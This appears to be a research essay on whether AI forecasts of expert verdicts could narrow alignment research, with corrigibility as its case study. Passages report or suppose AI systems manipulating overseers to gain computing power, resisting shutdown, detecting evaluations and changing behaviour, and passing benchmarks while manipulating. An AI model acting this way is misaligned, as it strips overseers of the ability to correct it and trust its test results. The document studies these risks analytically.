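Here N is 20, and the contribution φᵢ of decision dᵢ depends on that decision and on a set S(dᵢ) of K others. This is called an NK landscape. If K is zero, a team can improve each decision separately. In the main simulations K is 9, so changing one decision can lower the contributions of several others, and a team can get stuck with a strategy that no single change improves, even though much better strategies exist.

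In the model, the AI system can advise only on computational decisions, which make up half the total. In drug discovery, these might include how to screen molecules by computer, while the others might include how to design a trial that patients will stick to. In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking at its neighbours in a network and copying the most successful one. Otherwise it either consults the AI or tries changing one decision within its own expertise. It keeps a change only if its results improve.

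Fazelpour and colleagues compare three kinds of advice:

| Advice | What the AI recommends | Effect on final results, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The computational decisions of the most successful team | Helps only when the two halves of the problem are largely separate, and mainly at low to moderate use |
| Randomized | The computational decisions of a random team from the top 10% | Helps under similar conditions, but tolerates heavier use |
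| Personalized | The one computational change that would most improve this team's strategy | Helps under a much wider range of conditions |

They measure diversity by counting the decisions on which two teams differ and averaging over all pairs. Two teams that disagree on three decisions out of 20, for example, are three apart. They add up these averages over the whole run. Each community eventually settles on a single strategy, so the total reflects both how much variety the community had and how long that variety lasted. Uniform advice reduced this total by 25% on average.

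Moderate use of uniform advice sometimes improved the final results even though diversity fell sharply. With K at 9, each decision's contribution depends on that decision and nine others. Moderate use helped when at least eight of these ten were in the same half of the problem. When seven or fewer were, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. A successful team's computational decisions often worked only in combination with its other choices, which the advice ignored. Teams that tried those decisions and rejected them lost a round they could have used to explore for themselves.

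Uniform advice also helped weaker communities more. When each team had the expertise to explore only five decisions, the advice gave a small advantage that lasted to the end. When each team could explore 15, the advice produced substantial gains in the first tenth of the rounds, but these often turned into losses by the end because the teams had converged too soon.

An extra simulation helps explain why personalization worked. In it, the advice system again copied a whole block of decisions from another team, but chose the block that best suited the team asking. This did much better than uniform advice, so the improvement comes largely from matching the advice to the recipient. Fazelpour and colleagues stress that their personalized system is highly idealized, because it has access to a team's whole strategy and correctly predicts the effect of every change it considers.

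A verdict forecast resembles the uniform advice because everyone gets the same answer, and that answer reflects the current state of the community. Uniform advice did worst on problems whose parts depend on one another. Defining corrigibility is probably such a problem, since an adequate definition also depends on choices such as how developers train a system and who may shut it down. But uniform advice was most useful where expertise was thin, and alignment is a young field with few experts.

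The forecast could have a weaker effect than the advice because it predicts what colleagues will accept, and researchers can ignore it when they choose a project. But its effect could also be stronger. The simulated teams copy the strategy that has worked best so far and find out at once whether it works for them, while researchers who adopt a popular definition may not learn for years that it was a poor choice. In the model, a bad recommendation loses a team one round, and Fazelpour and colleagues expect the real loss to be far greater.

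### AI use and the range of research

The broadest evidence from real science comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to identify the papers that used AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

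The team represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where similar papers lie close together, and measured the range of topics by the width of the region that a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered a region 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers did. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that more people were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's work.

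The comparison by Hao and colleagues doesn't quite show that AI shrinks the range of topics science studies, which is how they describe the result. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could cover a narrower range than other papers while science as a whole barely changed. They also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The main factor they identified was data availability, because AI methods are easiest to use where data are plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding priority had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers used. Most of the period studied was also before AI systems could offer an opinion about a research question.

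Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied AI agents that propose research. They gave the agents sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas. They combined five agent designs with five language models, and every design included an instruction to look for something novel. They then compared the ideas with human papers using cosine distance, which measures how different two texts are in meaning.

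| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were less varied than human papers in 11 of the 12 broad fields, with mathematics the exception. Using several models closed only part of this gap, because ideas from different models were still only 0.570 apart on average. A stronger model didn't obviously help either, as GPT-5.4 had a larger gap than any of the four smaller open-weight models.

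However, the human papers came from many teams with their own data and interests, whereas the AI ideas in each set all started from the same few pages. The low keyword coverage also suggests a different problem from herding, since these agents stayed close to past work and covered the topics that became popular next less well than human researchers did. A field that followed verdict forecasts might instead cover those topics very well and neglect everything else.

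*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a system can have a strong record on individual ideas while the community's pool of ideas shrinks. If 100 researchers all pursue the same new idea, each project can score well for novelty while the field covers very little. A loss of diversity is therefore compatible with the finding in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how researchers use it.

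Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, suggests that a loss of diversity could lead to more novelty later, because AI pushes work into standard forms that are easier to carry between fields and combine. Ghafouri offers this as a framework to test, and expects the recovery only if people actively select and rework what AI gives them. If they simply defer, as a researcher does when she adopts a forecast verdict without judging the question herself, the recovery may never come.

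The clearest contrary evidence is in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each repeat 20 times a task from an earlier study, in which 73 human teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. The researchers judged Codex's methods to be as diverse as the human teams' and Claude Code's more so, and none of the agents' statistical models exactly matched a human team's. There was still some uniformity, as Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs.

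The same experiment tested what could sway the agents. When the prompt gave them an anti-immigration outlook, they changed their methods but not their overall conclusions. When it included an instruction to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. A verdict forecast resembles the stated outlook more than the instruction, which is mildly reassuring. But the example also shows that even when methods vary, the conclusions may not follow from them.

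### What else could explain the narrowing

None of these studies gave researchers a forecast of their field's verdict and tracked what they did next. The narrower range of AI papers in the *Nature* study could come from data availability, or from scientists with narrower interests adopting AI sooner. Tang and Yang's results could come from the starting papers, or from tendencies that language models share through their training. In Chupilkin's reading-list experiment, visible counts narrowed the agents' choices, but the agents were all copies of one model.

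The evidence on funding is even thinner, because these studies don't track how grant-makers respond to predicted opinion. Premise 4 therefore has good theoretical support under particular conditions, but only indirect evidence that those conditions hold in practice. The experiment with two opposing forecasts could provide a first direct test at little extra cost if researchers were also asked which definition they would spend the next year on, and grant-makers which one they would fund.

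## How an early verdict on corrigibility could become hard to reverse

Under premise 5, later forecasts rely on the narrowed research for evidence, so errors persist. Corrigibility is a good test case because researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions of what a corrigible system would do.

### Rival accounts of corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives four informal criteria for a corrigible system, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes in slightly shortened form. Such a system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

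The 2015 paper also gives a more formal list of five conditions for a system with a shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates them: the system shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the button, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, builds only systems that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. This list leaves out repair. A later version of the informal criteria, usually attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, makes repair optional because people might prefer a system to stay passive about its own shutdown.

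Other accounts are narrower or broader. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't resist when authorized people change its goals and constraints. Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that a system that tries to do what its overseers would approve of will be corrigible if they want it to be, and will help them fix its remaining flaws. Max Harms thinks developers can't count on corrigibility to emerge this way, and in 2024 he proposed making it a system's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes that goal as empowering designated people, the system's principals, to guide, correct and control the system.

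Carey and Everitt define a variant they call shutdown instructability, which depends only on how the system behaves and what follows from that. It has three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human asks the system to shut down, it certainly does.
- **Vigilance.** The system ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever the information she has implies that shutdown would be better for her.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave her, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline. This stops the system from making itself so indispensable that nobody can afford to turn it off.

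They prove that a system that meets all three has an expected value of at least zero for the human. Their account is also easier to test than the 2015 criteria, because testers don't have to work out what the system was trying to do.

Nayebi gives the system five separate scores. From most to least heavily weighted, they cover waiting for human approval, keeping the shutdown switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure on safety.

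### A broken shutdown button

Suppose an AI system running experiments in a chemistry laboratory notices that the cable to its shutdown button has snapped. The staff don't know, and nobody has told the system what to do if this happens. It could repair the cable, tell the staff, or say nothing and keep working.

The criteria of Soares and colleagues call for a repair or at least a warning, but Nayebi's formula favours leaving the cable alone. Let u be 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and let b and b′ be the system's beliefs before and after it acts. The score for keeping the switch usable is

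$$U_2 = -\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{b}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u]\,\right|.$$

If the system does nothing about the cable, it expects u to be 0 both before and after, so the score is 0. If it repairs the cable, u rises from 0 to 1 and the score falls to −1, the same penalty as for cutting a working cable. Warning the staff doesn't improve the truthfulness score either, because that score depends only on whether every statement is true, and a silent system makes no false ones. This is an inference from the formula, and Nayebi doesn't claim that systems should leave switches broken. An easy fix is to penalize only losses of access to the switch.

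In another example, from Carey and Everitt, a system that meets their three conditions might cure cancer while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power. It would still shut down if she asked. The cure does so much good that she is right not to ask, so the vigilance condition is also met. By the 2015 criteria, the system isn't corrigible because it manipulates her.

| Account | May the system leave the button broken and keep quiet? | Is the system that cures cancer and manipulates its overseer corrigible? |
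|---|---|---|
| The four criteria of 2015 | No | No |
| Shutdown instructability | No, unless a shutdown request would still reach it | It can be |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | No, because its principals would have less control | No, because manipulation takes control away from them |
| Five ranked scores | Yes, and a repair lowers its score | Not if it lies, but it might be if it misleads her with true statements |

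The answers in the last two rows are inferences from the definitions. The accounts overlap a good deal, and all of them rule out a system that tries to stop its operators from switching it off. But in cases like these, a system trained on one account would behave in a way that would count as a failure under another.

### People and money

Suppose 45% of alignment researchers would accept shutdown instructability as an adequate account of corrigibility if nobody released a forecast, but a predictor's operators announce that 62% will accept it. In the Case B field, where 30% of researchers join the predicted majority, 61.5% accept it, and the forecast looks very accurate. Suppose also that the majority is wrong, because the account leaves a gap that permits manipulation and highly capable systems will exploit it.

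Some researchers and funders will now leave the rival accounts, which makes the field's research less varied. Whether the mistake lasts depends on how easily they could return. Suppose ten people are developing an account that rules out all manipulation. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year and nobody pays for replacements, about three are left after five years. If the mistake then comes to light, and each specialist can train one more every three years, the group takes almost five years to grow back to ten.

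Losing people mainly delays a correction, unless the whole group disappears and newcomers can learn only from its papers. But the people who leave are the ones most likely to have noticed the mistake, so it may take longer to discover.

Few people work on some accounts of corrigibility. According to Wilbin, who interviewed Harms, no AI company is working on Harms's strategy. A forecast that his account would prevail might bring it more attention, but a forecast that it would fail could end work on it if it led even a handful of people to change jobs.

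### Benchmarks and training targets

A benchmark for shutdown instructability would probably test obedience thoroughly and use rough stand-ins for vigilance and caution, such as whether test users ask for shutdown in a few staged emergencies. Obedience is easy to score, since testers can ask a system to shut down and see whether it does. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human, which nobody knows how to write down. Carey and Everitt point out that developers who could write it down could build a system to pursue it directly, and would have much less need for shutdown instructions.

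Developers would then train systems to score well, and people would read the high scores as evidence that the account works. A system that manipulated its overseer into giving it more computing power would lose no points, because nothing in the account forbids it. A benchmark can also penalise good behaviour. If researchers built one on Nayebi's formula without the fix, a system that repaired its own shutdown button would lose points, and developers would train it not to make such repairs.

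Carey and Everitt's guarantee requires the human to be vigilant with probability one, which good test scores can't establish. Even after 3,000 independent tests without a lapse, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Real tests may establish less. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

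Changing the definition of corrigibility later means writing new tests, retraining systems and giving up comparisons with years of earlier results. The disruption grows with every system that developers train on the old definition, whether or not that definition was right. But challenging a benchmark is easier than rebuilding a lost group of specialists. One researcher could seriously undermine a benchmark with a convincing example of a system that passes the tests while manipulating its overseer.

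### The next predictor's training data

The Scientist AI's Predictor learns from a fixed dataset in each training run, but Bengio and colleagues allow later observations of its influence to be added to "a future enlarged dataset" for another run. This implies a feedback loop across runs even though no single run rewards the Predictor for its influence, but Bengio and colleagues do not make this claim themselves. For example, one Predictor could forecast that shutdown instructability will prevail, some researchers could follow the forecast and write papers that assume it, and the next Predictor would learn from those papers, without anyone intending the result.

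Suppose 100 researchers each publish a paper for or against the account before the next run. The 70 who judge for themselves split 45% to 55% against it, or on average 31.5 papers in favour and 38.5 opposed. The 30 who followed the forecast all write in favour, which brings the total to 61.5 in favour and 38.5 opposed. A Predictor that gave every paper equal weight would therefore lean towards the account. It would lean the other way only if it identified and discounted more than 23 of the 30 papers that followed the forecast.

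Besides modelling the effects of its own answers, the Predictor should, according to Bengio and colleagues, weigh competing theories by how well they fit direct observations, without having to accept the current consensus. But few direct observations bear on definitions of corrigibility.

The enlarged dataset also keeps everything from the old one. If the old one included 1,000 independent papers, again split 45% to 55%, the account would trail on a simple count until the fifth round of new papers. With only 100 older papers, it would lead after the first round. Corrigibility is a small topic in a young field, so its dataset is probably closer to the second case.

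Even perfect discounting would correct only the answer to a truth query. The verdict forecast should still be 61.5%, because the judgments of researchers who defer count toward the verdict.

### When people and an AI system count the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a similar loop between language models and their users. They hypothesize that the models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn the reinforced versions, until a population converges on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

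In the mathematical model, an AI adviser and N − 1 people, who never talk to one another, try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a fresh measurement with some random error. The adviser combines the people's beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and tells everyone the result. Each person then adds that result to her own evidence with a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other party's stated certainty at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong. The adviser's answer already contains the people's own beliefs, but they assume it is independent of them, so they count the same evidence again every time it comes back to them.

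The group reaches the true value only if the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less. Confidence that passes from the adviser to all the people and back is multiplied by this amount. If the product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while fresh measurements add only a constant amount each round, so new evidence soon has almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several values of the product. At 0.9 the beliefs approached the truth, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong number.

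With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions, from people to the predictor and from the predictor to people, are enough to cause lock-in. With 40 corrigibility researchers, the figure is about 0.16. If those researchers gave the predictor's answers a weight of 0.3, the next predictor would have to give the certainty in their papers a weight of less than one twelfth to keep the product of the two weights and the number of researchers below 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large group doesn't guarantee lock-in.

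In this model, any number other than exactly the right one is a "false" belief, so a group could lock in a false belief that is very close to the truth. The result is therefore less worrying than it sounds for numerical estimates, but if a field adopts the wrong definition, being close to the right one may not help. The model also assumes an endless supply of unbiased measurements, which is optimistic for conceptual questions, where researchers mostly get more arguments instead.

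Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions on four contentious topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the agents consulted an "authority" that they took to be an expert. It was another copy of the model, summarizing the agents' own opinions. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. The experimenters had told the agents how much to trust the authority and had given them no new evidence, so some convergence was almost inevitable. It is more surprising that the agents ended up at an extreme instead of compromising.

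The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, mainly ideas about morality, politics or religion, and checked whether the trend in diversity changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo.

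Over the whole period, though, the diversity of these ideas fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have learned to make better use of the models' capabilities. When they tracked the most active 1% of users individually, updates were associated with less diversity in all six versions of the analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

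They call this evidence preliminary and aren't sure why the drops occurred. Less variety in messages is also very different from a false belief that people can't correct. The model gives a clear reason to worry about recycled opinions, but the usage data add little support for premise 5.

### Whether the field would correct itself

Fields do abandon views they once accepted. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) argues that disruptive papers can start such a competition and replace an old programme, while papers that only consolidate accepted ideas entrench the old one. The paper also calls discussions of widespread stagnation across disciplines highly speculative. Geologists rejected continental drift for decades and accepted it in the 1960s only after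 new evidence from the sea floor.

Corrigibility researchers have corrected mistakes without any such evidence. One early method, utility indifference, gives a system a compensating reward when people ask it to shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing the request. Soares and colleagues worked out on paper that such a system might still neglect its shutdown mechanism or build other systems that don't obey shutdown commands.

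Harms found a worse fault in a formula he had proposed for measuring how much power a system gives its principals. The formula subtracted one term to set a baseline. A year later, while working on a toy problem, he realized that the subtraction would reward a system for ruining the universe, and he recommended discarding the formula. The error came to light through argument, but only because he kept examining his own work. He reported that none of the other researchers who read it seemed to have noticed the error, though few had checked the mathematics.

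Agreement also has benefits. Carey and Everitt complain that the lack of a clear definition made proposals hard to compare. With their own definition, they could compare several older methods and state what each would need to work. If a definition is partly a convention, the field may gain more from agreeing on one than from choosing the best.

But a field can get much of this benefit without a verdict on which definition is right, because its members can share a mathematical language and build on each other's results while they still disagree. Nayebi, for example, proves that a system with the five ranked scores is obedient. He then assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm, and uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to show that the system benefits its user. The proof builds on their work without accepting shutdown instructability as the definition of corrigibility.

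A bad account of corrigibility might also fail visibly once developers build systems on it. This is a realistic hope for the mechanics of shutdown, because testers can disconnect a button and watch what a system does. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which AI systems with incomplete objectives resisted shutdown. If the field adopted a formula that penalized repairs, somebody would probably notice within a few tests.

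Manipulation is much harder to catch this way, because a system that would manipulate its overseers but can't yet may behave just like one that never would. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence has to accept constraints it could overcome. It might do so because it values accepting them, or because it concludes that keeping people's trust is worthwhile. Alternatively, its architecture might make the constraints impossible to get around however capable it became, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture at the relevant level. A less capable system may comply only because it has no choice, in which case its good behaviour is poor evidence about a stronger successor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns against assuming, without enough testing, that a solution to corrigibility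 will carry over to high-stakes uses.

Good results could also hide the mistake. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A corrigible system can do harm, for example if its overseers make bad decisions, and a system that isn't corrigible can do good. If a manipulative system cured cancer, most people would count that as a success for the account it was built on.

Premise 5 is therefore weak for the parts of corrigibility that testers can already check, such as whether a system shuts down on request or repairs its button. It is much more plausible for manipulation, where a wrong account could pass every test until systems were capable enough for the failure to be dangerous. Before then, someone would probably have to find the flaw by rereading the definition, as Harms did. A forecast that most experts will accept the definition gives people less reason to try.

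## When consulting the forecast improves a field's judgment

A researcher who only wants the right answer may still do best by following the forecast. Suppose she judges definitions correctly 70% of the time, and the predictor's operators release the majority verdict of 11 colleagues who are each as accurate as she is and who judged alone. That majority is right 92% of the time, so adopting it cuts her error rate from 30% to 8%. If the 11 had all copied one person, the majority would be right 70% of the time and she would gain nothing. If their verdicts traced back to three people, with three or four verdicts each, the majority would be right 78% of the time.

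The size of the majority also matters. If definition D started at even odds, a 7–4 split in its favor among independent judges raises the odds that it is adequate to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. Even if her own evidence points the other way, she should be about 84% confident in D.

All of this assumes that her colleagues do better than chance on the question. If each of them were right only 45% of the time, the majority of 11 would be right 37% of the time, and adding more people like them would lower that further. This is a real possibility, given Carlsmith's low opinion of the human record on conceptual questions.

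### Who pays for the gain

Once our researcher has seen the majority verdict of 11 equally good judges, her own evidence can't make her more accurate, because at most it turns a 6–5 split into a tie. If forming her own view takes a month, she has no selfish reason to do it.

The field would still benefit from that month of work. If two more people judge D independently, the majority of 13 is right 93.8% of the time. In a field of 101, the other 88 members each become 1.6 percentage points more accurate, which adds up to about 1.4 more correct verdicts. But the two who did the work benefit no more than anyone else. If everyone therefore leaves it undone, the forecast stays at 11 judgments and is wrong on about one question in 13, whereas a majority of 101 independent judgments would almost never be wrong.

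But the field loses no evidence when someone who has none defers to a forecast. Suppose 110 researchers face ten yes-or-no questions and each has time to study only one. If they divide the questions evenly, each question gets 11 independent verdicts. Without a forecast, a researcher has a 70% chance of being right on her own question and a 50% chance on each of the other nine, for an average of 52%. If everyone adopts the majority verdict on all ten, the average is 92%. Grant-makers and newcomers have no evidence of their own on almost every question. This is the best argument for consulting verdict forecasts, and it is a strong one because nobody can study everything. The field does lose evidence when people defer on questions they would otherwise have studied.

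### What could show that the verdict was wrong

The damage from a mistaken self-fulfilling verdict depends on what could later expose the mistake. Some questions have a later external test. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects 11,488 pairs of research ideas, each pair with a benchmark result showing which idea did better. If a forecast leads most of a field to favour the worse idea in a pair, the first team to run both on the benchmark will discover the mistake. Until then the field wastes effort, and the forecast may prolong the waste by making the comparison look pointless. But one sceptic with enough computing power can run the comparison without persuading anyone else first.

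Other questions are partly about what a word should mean. Conventions of this kind are self-fulfilling even without a forecast, since a word means what people expect one another to mean by it. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether a model trained only on text could understand language. They deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word. Of those who took a side, 51% said it could. If a forecast of 60% had persuaded undecided researchers, and the broad usage, under which such models can understand language, had become standard, nobody would have needed to believe anything false about what the models can do. People who preferred the narrow usage could have used another word for what they meant.

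A convention can still do harm if it hides a distinction that people need. One respondent in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) pointed out that some people use "AI alignment" for a very ambitious technical goal, while others mean that an AI acts roughly like a well-intentioned person. She thought the second, more modest goal could be outright dangerous. If the modest meaning became standard, people might hear that researchers had solved alignment and conclude that the ambitious problem was solved too.

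Consulting a forecast is dangerous when a question has a right answer but no available test. A second poll, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), included the statement "Current AIs are capable of suffering". A model's reports about its feelings are poor evidence because, as one respondent noted, a user can get it to express bliss or torment by asking it to pretend. If a forecast tips the field towards "no" when the true answer is "yes", researchers move to other subjects, later surveys repeat the "no", and the AIs continue to suffer without any result showing that the field is wrong. A majority "no" would also hide the same respondent's argument that suffering has a low probability but high expected importance.

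Not everyone accepts that this question has a right answer. One respondent doubted that conscious experience, as people usually conceive of it, exists at all. A question can become testable, as deceptive alignment did, but only if the people who might invent the test don't abandon the question because of a forecast.

### Corrigibility as a word and as a design

Researchers can test whether a dispute is about a word by dropping the word and seeing what disagreement remains. If alignment researchers stopped using "corrigible" and described what each proposed system does, they would not need to argue over whether the label fits a system that leaves a broken shutdown button alone. They could call that design "passive" and one that repairs the button "self-repairing". A forecast that helped them settle on these names early would save them time.

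Developers would still have to choose which design to build. They would also need to know whether a system that meets a given definition would manipulate its overseers once it became capable enough, and a vote can't change whether it would.

A forecast that 62% of experts will accept D therefore mixes at least two judgments. Some experts may accept D as a reasonable way to use the word, and others as a safe target for training. Herding on the word is mostly harmless, but herding on the training target is less so because testers can't yet rule out later manipulation. Our researcher wants to spend a year building on D, and developers may eventually train systems to satisfy it, so the judgment about training is the one that matters to the researcher. For the researcher's purposes, defining corrigibility belongs with the questions that have a right answer but no available test, even though part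 of the argument is about a word.

An early convention could also make the harder question easier to overlook. Once everyone calls systems that satisfy D corrigible, the definition seems to have already settled whether a corrigible system would manipulate us.

### Correcting false beliefs about colleagues

Researchers can follow a perceived majority without consulting a forecast, because they already have beliefs about what their colleagues think, and these beliefs are often wrong. Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents for their own views and had them predict how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also greatly underestimated how many colleagues wanted more insights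 from neighbouring fields.

Michael and colleagues suggest that an early-career researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she believes the community doesn't value it. If she is mistaken about the community, she is herding towards a majority that doesn't exist, and an accurate forecast could correct her mistake.

The forecast wouldn't have to be especially good to improve on people's guesses. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions missed by 20.9 percentage points on average, and even the most accurate group, who were only slightly confident, missed by 18.5. Someone who guessed 50% for each of the 17 statements in the survey's first four parts would have missed by about 14.5 points, though the comparison is inexact because the respondents' errors cover the whole survey. The 327 researchers whose answers counted were only about 5% of those eligible,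 many of them had found the survey through Twitter, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT.

Alignment researchers have shown the same weakness on some subjects. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked about 125 of them similar pairs of questions. Respondents knew which lines of research their colleagues found promising, and that theoretical work such as corrigibility was relatively unpopular. But they wrongly believed that most colleagues expected artificial general intelligence within five years, and that most saw alignment research as incompatible with advancing AI's capabilities. A forecast of their colleagues' views would have been much more useful to them on timelines than on research priorities.

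Correcting a false belief can still leave the field's verdict distorted. In a Case B field, where deferring researchers all join whichever side they think is winning, an accurate forecast of 45% support for D would replace a false majority for D with an exaggerated majority against it.

A predictor trained on published text could also easily underestimate how divided a field is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews, found the AI safety field more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer, and noted that many of its opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Polling researchers directly avoids this problem, though it takes longer.

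### The 2026 community polls

Brazilek and her co-organisers ran their two polls partly because the people they spoke to had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood. The organisers work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. The first poll opened on 16 June 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, and the second followed on 30 July.

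For the second poll, a panel of 14 researchers responded in private to 14 statements on an 11-point scale. Forum users then voted on those statements and one more, casting 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* reports the results as averages from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

The two groups differed most on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The panel leaned towards the view that, at the margin, work on AI s-risks matters more than work on existential risks (+1.2), while forum users leaned against it by the same amount (−1.2). Forum users were also much surer that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal workings. Among forum users, 84% agreed, while the panel was close to evenly divided (+0.4).

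The "verdict of the alignment community" depends heavily on whom you count. CaML acknowledges that most of the panel focuses on s-risks. One reader estimated that close to half of the 14 panelists worked mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering, and said nobody would consider that typical of alignment researchers. Forum users volunteered, so they aren't a random sample either. A predictor could forecast either group's answers perfectly and still mislead someone who took them for the whole field's views.

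Some respondents also had trouble with the wording of the statements. One complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms. Another changed an answer considerably after reading someone else's comment and realizing that he had misread the statement. His new answer is better evidence of his opinion than the old one, even though another person influenced it.

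The item with the most agreement also had undefined terms. Eighty-nine percent of the forum users thought that if alignment continues to promote traits such as being "helpful, harmless, honest, corrigible", compassion should be among them. One user who disagreed said that compassion is ill-defined and can be read in more or less paternalistic ways. Most of the users like compassion, then, but they may want different systems.

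CaML's results can correct a reader's impression of these two groups. Unlike the surveys by Michael and Berg, they can't measure how wrong people's impressions had been, because they don't include respondents' predictions of one another's answers.

### How well anyone can predict expert judgment

The 2018 project by Evans and colleagues, on which the research organisation Ought collaborated, shows how hard it was for earlier systems to predict people's considered judgments. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to a larger plan to train fast systems that predict what people would conclude after careful thought. The team collected about 25,000 judgments on numerical comparisons and political claims. Each participant gave a probability within seconds and could revise it over the next few minutes, and the algorithms had to predict the final answer.

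The best algorithm, which ignored both the content of the question and the identity of the person, had a mean squared error of 0.098 on the numerical questions and 0.123 on the political ones. Always predicting 50% would have given 0.138 and 0.137. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test, because the slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones and differences between people were hard to separate from noise. They also asked researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their work, which is closer to a verdict forecast, but too few volunteers answered.

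One of their comparisons shows how far people's judgments can be from the truth. A model given every correct answer, which predicted that everyone would give that answer with full confidence, had errors of 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than predicting 50% every time. When the model predicted people's average answer to true and to false statements, its errors fell to about 0.11. The correct answers helped a lot, but only when combined with information about how people respond to true and false statements.

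In 2020, Ought ran a contest to predict how the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah would update a forecast. Shah first spent about half an hour on a probability distribution for when a majority of leading researchers working on artificial general intelligence would agree with safety concerns. Entrants then posted arguments to change his mind and predicted the distribution he would reach after reading the whole thread. The most accurate prediction earned $200, and a second $200 went to an argument drawn at random, with better odds for arguments that had influenced Shah more.

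Shah raised his probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and his probability that a majority would agree only after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. The winner, Ethan Perez, assumed that Shah wouldn't move much and adjusted the original distribution based on the number of comments and upvotes favouring each change. Perez's forecast went in the opposite direction from his own view. He had argued that Shah should push his dates back by about five years, but he predicted that Shah would become more optimistic because the other comments favoured that.

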